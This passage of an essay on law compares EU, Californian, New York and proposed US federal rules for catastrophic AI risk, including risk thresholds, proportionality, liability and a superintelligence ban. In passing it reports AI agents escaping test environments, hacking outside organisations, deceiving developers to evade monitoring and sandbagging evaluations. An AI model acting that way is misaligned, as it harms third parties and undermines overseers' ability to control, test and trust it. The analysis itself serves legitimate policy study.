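The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. All companies that supply these models, which the Act calls providers, have some duties on transparency and copyright, but the heavier safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike some American AI laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

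High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2) of the Act, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the rules, read literally, treat any of the most advanced models as systemically risky, even one with near-perfect safeguards. It argues that, to be classified this way, a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The standard also moves as the best models improve, so an older model may stop meeting it while remaining just as dangerous.

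A provider whose model meets the technical test must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the provider can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. This puts the burden of argument on the company, whereas in the benzene case the American agency had to show a significant risk before it could set a limit. The EU's threshold is also easier to defend than a ban at the same level would be, because crossing it only triggers further duties.

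### Article 55 and the power to recall a model

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must report serious incidents without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

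Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself or having others test it, and ordering a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined merely for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

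Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. This fits the necessity test, since the Commission looks for a milder solution before imposing a harsher one. A recall would work well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers but would do little about one that people have already downloaded.

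### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk were asked extra questions about Article 55. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

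Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to the first real test of the rules. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. A spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was assessing the companies' replies by 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

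The companies have a serious legal defence. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If the lawyers are right, the EU's main rules on catastrophic AI risk don't cover the stage at which people might first lose control of a model. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of these models as well as from their sale and use. A court may have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

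Critics also complain that enforcement is slow and under-resourced (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). With 36 evaluators, the Commission will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it, so the documentation requirements matter a great deal.

### Proportionality and precaution in the Code of Practice

Those details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies.

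The Code refers to both European principles, proportionality and precaution. Under recital (c), risk assessment, mitigation and the detail of the paperwork should all be proportionate to the risk. Under recital (g), the precautionary principle is important where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Signatories therefore have to take account of how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving.

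Precaution has a narrower role here than in the antibiotic cases, where it justified a ban. In the Code, it explicitly requires only that providers looking for risks consider where the technology is heading as well as what it can do today. This is still useful, because a provider that waited for complete data on a fast-moving technology would be assessing models that were already out of date.

Providers then have to apply these principles through three measures. Under Measure 3.4, a provider estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It may express these estimates in numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

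Measure 4.1 covers how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The provider sets measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify how these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin, which is an allowance for error between the estimated risk and the accepted risk. The margin must account for the possibility that testers missed some of what the model can do, that its abilities will improve after the assessment, or that someone will get around the safeguards.

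Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and then repeat the assessment.

Basing the tiers on capabilities partly avoids the problem of deep uncertainty, because evaluators can test capabilities directly. The weakness is that the provider still has to explain how a capability leads to a risk.

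### Releasing a model that might help a biological attacker

For example, an imaginary provider has a new model that is very good at biology, and it isn't sure whether the model would help someone cause a pandemic. All the figures below are invented.

The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of biological attacks. The provider writes a scenario in which a person with some laboratory training uses the model to make and release a dangerous virus. It then gathers evidence from published research, experts and its own tests. It could cite the 2025 trial in which AI did not help novices, though the person in the scenario is not a novice. The provider must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

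Its experts guess that ten people a year will make a serious attempt. Without the model, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and with its full help the chance is 3 in 10,000. Safeguards deny that help to nine of the ten. The model therefore adds this much risk:

10 attempts × 2/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 5,000 a year

If a successful attack would kill a million people, the model adds 200 expected deaths a year. Some experts think the extra help is worthless and others think it is ten times greater than assumed here, so the estimates range from zero to 2,000. The provider may include these estimates in its report, or it may just write "probability: unlikely, impact: high".

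It has also set three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain textbook biology | Applies ordinary usage rules |
| 2 | Give a trained person substantial practical help with a known virus | Filters biological questions and gives fuller access only to vetted researchers |
| 3 | Help design a virus worse than any known one | Does not release the model |

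In tests the model scores just below tier 2. Because the tests may have missed something, the provider applies its safety margin, treats the model as tier 2 and adds the filters. Its report explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and lists what would change that conclusion, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the filters. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale. The provider generally has to update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable.

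This is a much better record than officials would otherwise have. They could ask why the experts assumed ten attempts, or run their own tests of the filters. But the number of attempts is a guess that no laboratory test can improve, and the provider makes the crucial judgment about what risk is "acceptable".

### Acceptable to whom

The Code sets no common level of acceptable risk. Another company with the same model and the same evidence could decide that 1 in 5,000 is far too high, and both would have followed the procedure. The more cautious company would lose customers to the other. In the *Pfizer* case, public authorities set the level of protection, but under the Code a company sets it first. The AI Office can object, but it has no official figure to hold the company to.

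However, a common level would be hard to enforce if nobody could measure whether a model met it. Capability tiers are at least testable. Signatories must also generally keep up with the state of the art in safety, which should make it harder for one company to fall far behind the others.

The Code also doesn't require a numerical probability. This is reasonable where a number would be little more than a guess, but the same words can describe very different risks. A 1-in-100 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths might both be called "unlikely" and "high impact", although the first amounts to 10 expected deaths and the second to 1,000. Alexy's formula has the same defect, since its scale stops at "serious".

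The Code's third omission is a step for weighing a risk against the model's benefits when a provider decides whether that risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues encourage safeguards that leave useful abilities intact, for example in medical research, but under the Code a model that speeds up vaccine research gets no explicit credit over one that writes advertisements. An American analyst would price the 200 expected deaths at $2 billion a year, or $20 billion on the pessimistic estimate, and approve the release if the benefits were larger.

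I think there is good reason to leave benefits out, because the company weighing them would also collect the profits. But people rarely judge a risk acceptable without thinking about what they get in return. They accept the danger of surgery, for example, because it may cure them. Providers will probably consider benefits anyway, and the Code gives them no reason to show how.

### From the first draft to the final text

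*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) used a fuller version of proportionality, which required measures to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for what they would achieve.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Suitable, necessary and not excessive | "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary, and scrutiny is proportionate to the risk |
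| Uncertain risks of severe harm | Stricter measures | Precaution when identifying risks |
| Unlikely but high-impact risks | A named category | No such category, though speed and irreversibility count |
| Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Six, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |

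The final glossary keeps two of the three steps but omits the ban on excessive burdens. Proportionality still binds the Commission under EU law whatever the Code contains, so a company facing a recall could argue in court that the burden was excessive.

The change in how the drafters handled severe but uncertain risks is a greater loss. The first draft included the idea that a provider facing such a risk would have to mitigate it or robustly show that the harm was extremely unlikely. This would have put the burden of proof on the provider, as a strong version of the precautionary principle does. The final text also requires a justification before release, but it doesn't specify how unlikely a disaster must be.

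Both versions also allow lighter scrutiny of models that resemble ones already in safe use. In the final text, a provider may use a model as a safe reference if, among other conditions, the model was on the market before the Code was published. A record of safe use is reasonable evidence about frequent, moderate harms but weak evidence about rare disasters, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a disaster has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through its first year without one.

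### The lawmakers' letter

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They thought the drafters had gone beyond their authority. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament: Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune, Petar Vitanov, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

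They objected that the draft Code required too little. It made assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and they argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. They thought the drafters had confused the test for which models are covered with the list of risks that providers of those models must assess. Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign the final Code, which it said went far beyond the Act.

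The drafters responded in the final text by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for systemic risks. The examples they must draw on include discrimination and threats to democratic processes. But signatories must fully assess these risks only if they find that the risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The drafters took these conditions from the definition in Article 3(65), so the wording supports their approach. The lawmakers can cite recital 110 of the Act, which mentions harmful bias and disinformation among the systemic risks even though much weaker models also cause both.

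For catastrophic risks, the dispute changes little. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were compulsory in the first draft and still are.

### How much testing is proportionate

A provider can always run one more evaluation, so the AI Office needs a way to decide when it has asked for enough. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the legal test of proportionality to this question in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

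They call an evaluation suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to the specific danger and meet scientific standards. An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

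Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluations:

| Evaluation | How it works | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Gives the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw | Low |
| BountyBench | Sets a wider range of tasks, closer to what security experts do | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Tests the model on a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest |

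All three are useful, because each can provide a level of information that the others can't provide with fewer resources. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with the one that takes the fewest resources. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when told where to look, it probably can't attack real software. If it succeeds, the regulator can require harder tests. To reconcile this approach with the precautionary principle, Mougan and colleagues put considerable weight on continuing to test until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

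This approach is a sensible way to avoid wasting effort on weak models. It would save little effort on the strongest ones, since a model that can break into a hardened network would presumably pass the first test. It also works only if the model performs as well as it can. The Code's definition of deception includes a model recognising a test and deliberately performing badly, in which case an early failure would be falsely reassuring.

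They leave the final weighing to a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". For catastrophic risks, a break-even analysis usually favours more testing. An evaluation that costs €2 million and might help avert a €100 billion disaster pays for itself if it cuts the probability by 1 in 50,000. But a test lowers the risk only if someone acts on the result. If the test has a 1-in-100 chance of leading the provider to add safeguards, those safeguards must cut the probability of disaster by 1 in 500 for the test to break even. The value of the test therefore depends on Measure 4.2 and on whether the provider would hold back a model it wants to sell.

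### Teichmann on reasonable and residual risk

Teichmann, a legal scholar, proposes making "acceptable" more precise by interpreting the AI Act through a rule from industrial safety that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this rule, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, and others are too small to require action. A company must keep reducing any risk between these extremes until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It must then be able to explain why people should tolerate the remaining, or residual, risk.

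Teichmann applies this mainly to another part of the Act, on high-risk AI systems such as those that sort job applications or help run power grids. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. He concludes that providers should not release a system if even state-of-the-art safeguards cannot achieve this. The same reasoning would improve the justification for the biology model, because its provider would have to explain why it stopped at filters that deny help to 90% of attackers, and what it would cost to reach 99%.

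This approach also brings back the cost-benefit comparison that the Code omits, but it strongly favours safety, because a company can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

It is difficult to decide where intolerable risk begins, and Teichmann acknowledges that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms to rights. For industrial accidents, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has suggested that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary biology model's accident has exactly that probability, but it would kill a million people. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year, and no provider could show that a new model meets it.

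## American state laws and federal bills on catastrophic AI risk

Teichmann's rule would make European companies compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. Cost-benefit analysis is the usual American method, but American AI law mostly doesn't require it. This is because legislatures wrote the main statutes, and the presidential orders that require it bind only federal agencies.

Courts also require little justification from legislatures. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that lawmakers may base an ordinary economic statute on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A European authority that relied on speculation would lose in court, and OSHA lost the benzene case even though it had more than speculation to support its rule. State laws are somewhat more vulnerable to challenge because judges can strike one down if its burden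 on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but they seldom do.

A legislature may therefore act against a possible catastrophe without proof of the risk or an estimate of its cost. California lawmakers still argued at length about evidence, and some of the wording they considered would have reintroduced cost-benefit reasoning.

### "Unreasonable risk" in SB 1047

The first major attempt to legislate on catastrophic AI risk was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm".

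The bill's definition of critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity, and it gave no number for "mass casualties".

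An earlier version of the bill was much closer to a strong precautionary principle. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety. The German judges in the collider case applied a similar standard, saying that the state must practically exclude an apocalyptic outcome. The final bill allowed a developer to release a model with some chance of causing mass deaths, unless that chance was unreasonable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defended the ban on unreasonable risk as one for "extreme cases" only, and as the least that Californians should expect from the industry.

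California's SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable" risk, but it listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk. The list left out the probability of harm and the cost of preventing it. But the list was not conclusive, and American judges already had a well-known test for reasonable care, the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

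### Learned Hand's formula

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank. The attendant who should have been aboard had been ashore for 21 hours, and a court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner was negligent if:

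B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbor was crowded and barges were constantly being moved.

Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is:

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

If a precaution would remove the risk completely, the developer has a duty to the public to take it when it costs less than $100 million. If it would only halve the risk, the limit is $50 million. Whether a precaution is required also depends on which ones come before it. Once a filter has cut the risk to 1 in 100,000, the remaining expected loss is $10 million, so the developer need not spend $20 million to remove the rest.

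This is cost-benefit analysis, but a judge or jury does it after the accident instead of an official doing it before. It considers severity, which Justice Stevens's examples of individual odds left out. It can also count benefits, because a court can treat the loss of a useful product as part of the burden. If the only way to remove the risk were to cancel a model worth $300 million to its users, the developer could release it without being negligent.

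The formula's result depends on the probability of harm, which is very uncertain for AI. For a $1 trillion loss, the developer owes $1 million of precautions if *P* is one in a million, and $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. A plaintiff normally has to prove negligence, and may lose if they cannot show that the higher probability is right. The considerations in SB 1047 would have helped here, because a court can judge whether a developer investigated a danger properly even if nobody can calculate how likely it was.

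### The veto and the demand for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, without claiming that a catastrophe was too improbable to regulate. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly models are gaining dangerous abilities.

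Newsom also objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and the public could feel safer than it was. This is a good objection to any limit based on computing power. His complaint that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks is weaker. The threshold only determined which developers had to assess their models, and a large but harmless model would have passed the "unreasonable risk" test, although its developer would still have paid for audits and paperwork.

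In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed bill, called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. But his main support for this was that leading AI experts had helped write the bill. The press release also cites a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is evidence that researchers were worried, but not of how likely the harm was or how it would occur.

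Newsom's concern about the lack of evidence was reasonable in 2024. Evaluators did not report a model taking over even a small, weakly defended simulated network until 2026. But SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. His concern was therefore a reason to keep the testing requirements, even without the ban on release.

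California did so to some extent the following year. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Newsom convened an expert group after the veto, and its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned these recommendations into law.

### "Foreseeable and material" risk in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

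California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and its text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

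California and New York define a "catastrophic risk" in the same words:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Risk that counts | "Unreasonable" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" |
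| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum civil penalty for a developer's safety violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

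"Foreseeable" excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones, but neither word specifies a probability. A developer could argue that a 1-in-10,000 chance is immaterial, and the state's attorney general could answer that it is material when thousands of people might die. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance is not "probable" in ordinary English, so the amended wording suits unlikely catastrophes better.

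The definition sets a minimum harm but doesn't distinguish between harms above it. A model that might kill 51 people and one that might kill everyone both pose a catastrophic risk, and their developers have the same duties. Both states' legislatures declared in their findings that developers should take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to the European idea of proportionality. California's findings also call for balancing AI's benefits against material risks. But these are statements of intent, and neither state turned them into a duty to weigh risks or benefits.

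The "single incident" requirement creates another gap. If a thousand criminals each used a model to steal $2 million in separate attacks, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no attack would come near the threshold. SB 1047 would have counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also dropped the single-incident requirement.

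Unlike SB 1047, the two statutes do not forbid developers to release a dangerous model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about that risk. The state can penalise them for breaking their own rules or for misleading the public about the risk. Developers choose those rules, however, so a company could comply by openly publishing a reckless framework. They also do not have to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, as companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must.

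The states mainly get information. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This information provides some of the evidence that Newsom wanted, but a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when Mythos 5 attacked a software project belonging to real people in July 2026, so the reporting rule would probably not have applied.

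There is an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. By contrast, the Great American AI Act draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception. Near misses are among the best evidence available about a danger that has never happened, so a good reporting rule would cover both deception and other incidents that cause no harm.

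SB 53 also identifies frontier models by the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom criticised in SB 1047. The California legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. The need for developers to know in advance helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing computing power. Developers can calculate it before training a model, but often learn how dangerous the model is only afterwards.

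### Losses too large to pay

The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are tiny compared with the losses the laws are meant to prevent. Under California's SB 53, a company that skipped a $100 million precaution promised in its framework would face a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $1 billion of compute could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, and the state could also have sought punitive damages.

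Both enacted statutes leave other legal duties in place, so injured people can still sue for negligence. In theory, this gives developers an incentive that the penalties do not, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that Hand's formula requires.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains why this fails for the largest harms in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion, a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt it, but it would lose no more than $50 billion. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, its expected payment is:

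1/10,000 × $50 billion = $5 million

A developer that cared only about money would therefore spend at most $5 million on a precaution worth $100 million to society. Insurance solves this problem for car accidents, but no insurer could cover a loss of this size. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of liability would provide no incentive.

Weil's main remedy is to make developers who cause a smaller accident also pay for the catastrophic risk they took. They would pay through punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation to the victim. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also allow them when an accident shows that the developer was running a risk too large to insure.

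In the example, the part of the expected loss that the developer would never pay is $95 million. Suppose that the same carelessness also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident, such as a model shutting down a hospital's computers. The punitive damages that restore the missing incentive are:

$95 million ÷ 1/100 = $9.5 billion

The developer can afford this, and the 1-in-100 chance of having to pay it gives the developer a reason to spend the full $100 million. Weil would add compulsory liability insurance and strict liability, under which victims need not prove that the developer was careless.

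I find this more promising than asking a regulator to predict a catastrophe from nothing, because a court would have a real accident to study. But the court would still have to estimate the probability of the larger disaster. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be $950 million, a tenth of the $9.5 billion the developer would have paid. The larger award could also be unconstitutional. If the hospital lost $20 million, punitive damages of $9.5 billion would be 475 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the harm or more will be lawful.

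The remedy also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. That seems likely for cyberattacks, since a model that could shut down a national power grid would probably damage something smaller first. It is less certain for loss of control, because a model could behave well until people could no longer stop it, leaving the courts no earlier accident to punish.

### Who must prove what in the federal bills

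By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on the most capable models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could withhold approval if the evaluations were inconclusive, so the developer would have to satisfy the government, much as makers of medicines and pesticides do in Europe.

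Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet. The government would have to decide that a model was dangerous and then intervene. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the version introduced in July 2026 gave an official a similar power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Of the three proposals, this one is most like the workplace safety law in the benzene case, where the agency had to establish the risk first.

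The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, does some of both. Developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organisations. Officials would therefore depend less on other people's evidence when defending a decision.

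Suppose experts put the chance that a new model causes a $1 trillion disaster at anywhere from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100, and that releasing the model would bring $1 billion in benefits. A cost-benefit analyst would approve the release if the chance were below 1 in 1,000, but the experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait until the regulator was satisfied, while the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless officials made a case against it. Under the SAFE AI Act, whether the release could go ahead would depend on how the standards treated such uncertainty and how much danger the Secretary considered unacceptable.

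Hashim and colleagues describe no cost-benefit test in any of the three bills, though a word like "unacceptably" leaves room for one. The White House or a court could also weigh costs against benefits after Congress passed a bill, because the White House normally reviews an agency's major rules and a developer could challenge a safety standard in court.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government regulate without judging any particular model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. Officials could justify a limit on capability growth by showing that models were improving faster than anyone could test them, which is easier to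 establish than the probability of a catastrophe. This power is the most precautionary in the three proposals, though it stops short of the ban on superintelligence that other members of Congress want. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, liability would follow from the action itself, so a victim would apparently not have to prove that the developer had skipped a worthwhile precaution. Courts would then avoid the hardest part of Hand's formula, but a developer still could not pay more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion would have no financial reason to consider the other $950 billion of a trillion-dollar loss.

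## Proposals to ban superintelligent AI and worst-case reasoning

The SAFE AI Act would let officials slow AI development. Another bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw the most capable systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. The bill is the clearest example of worst-case precaution in AI legislation because its ban would apply even if a developer showed that a catastrophe was unlikely.

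### What the bill would ban and pause

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind, so an AI that outperformed people at most tasks would be illegal even if its developer had excellent evidence that it was safe. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

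The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and any one of them is enough to ban a system. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

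The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The pause would have no fixed end date, so it would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the department.

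People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, objects that the ban would apply to AI already in use. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research on smarter AI and to hack into computers, both traits the bill lists. This is a serious problem for the bill, because the permanent ban on precursor traits would remove the leading models from the market, while the pause alone would leave existing models there. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might bring a model back without the banned trait. But engineers would struggle to remove a model's ability to do AI research without damaging its ability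 to write ordinary software.

In November 2026, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

### Whether the sponsors argue from the worst case

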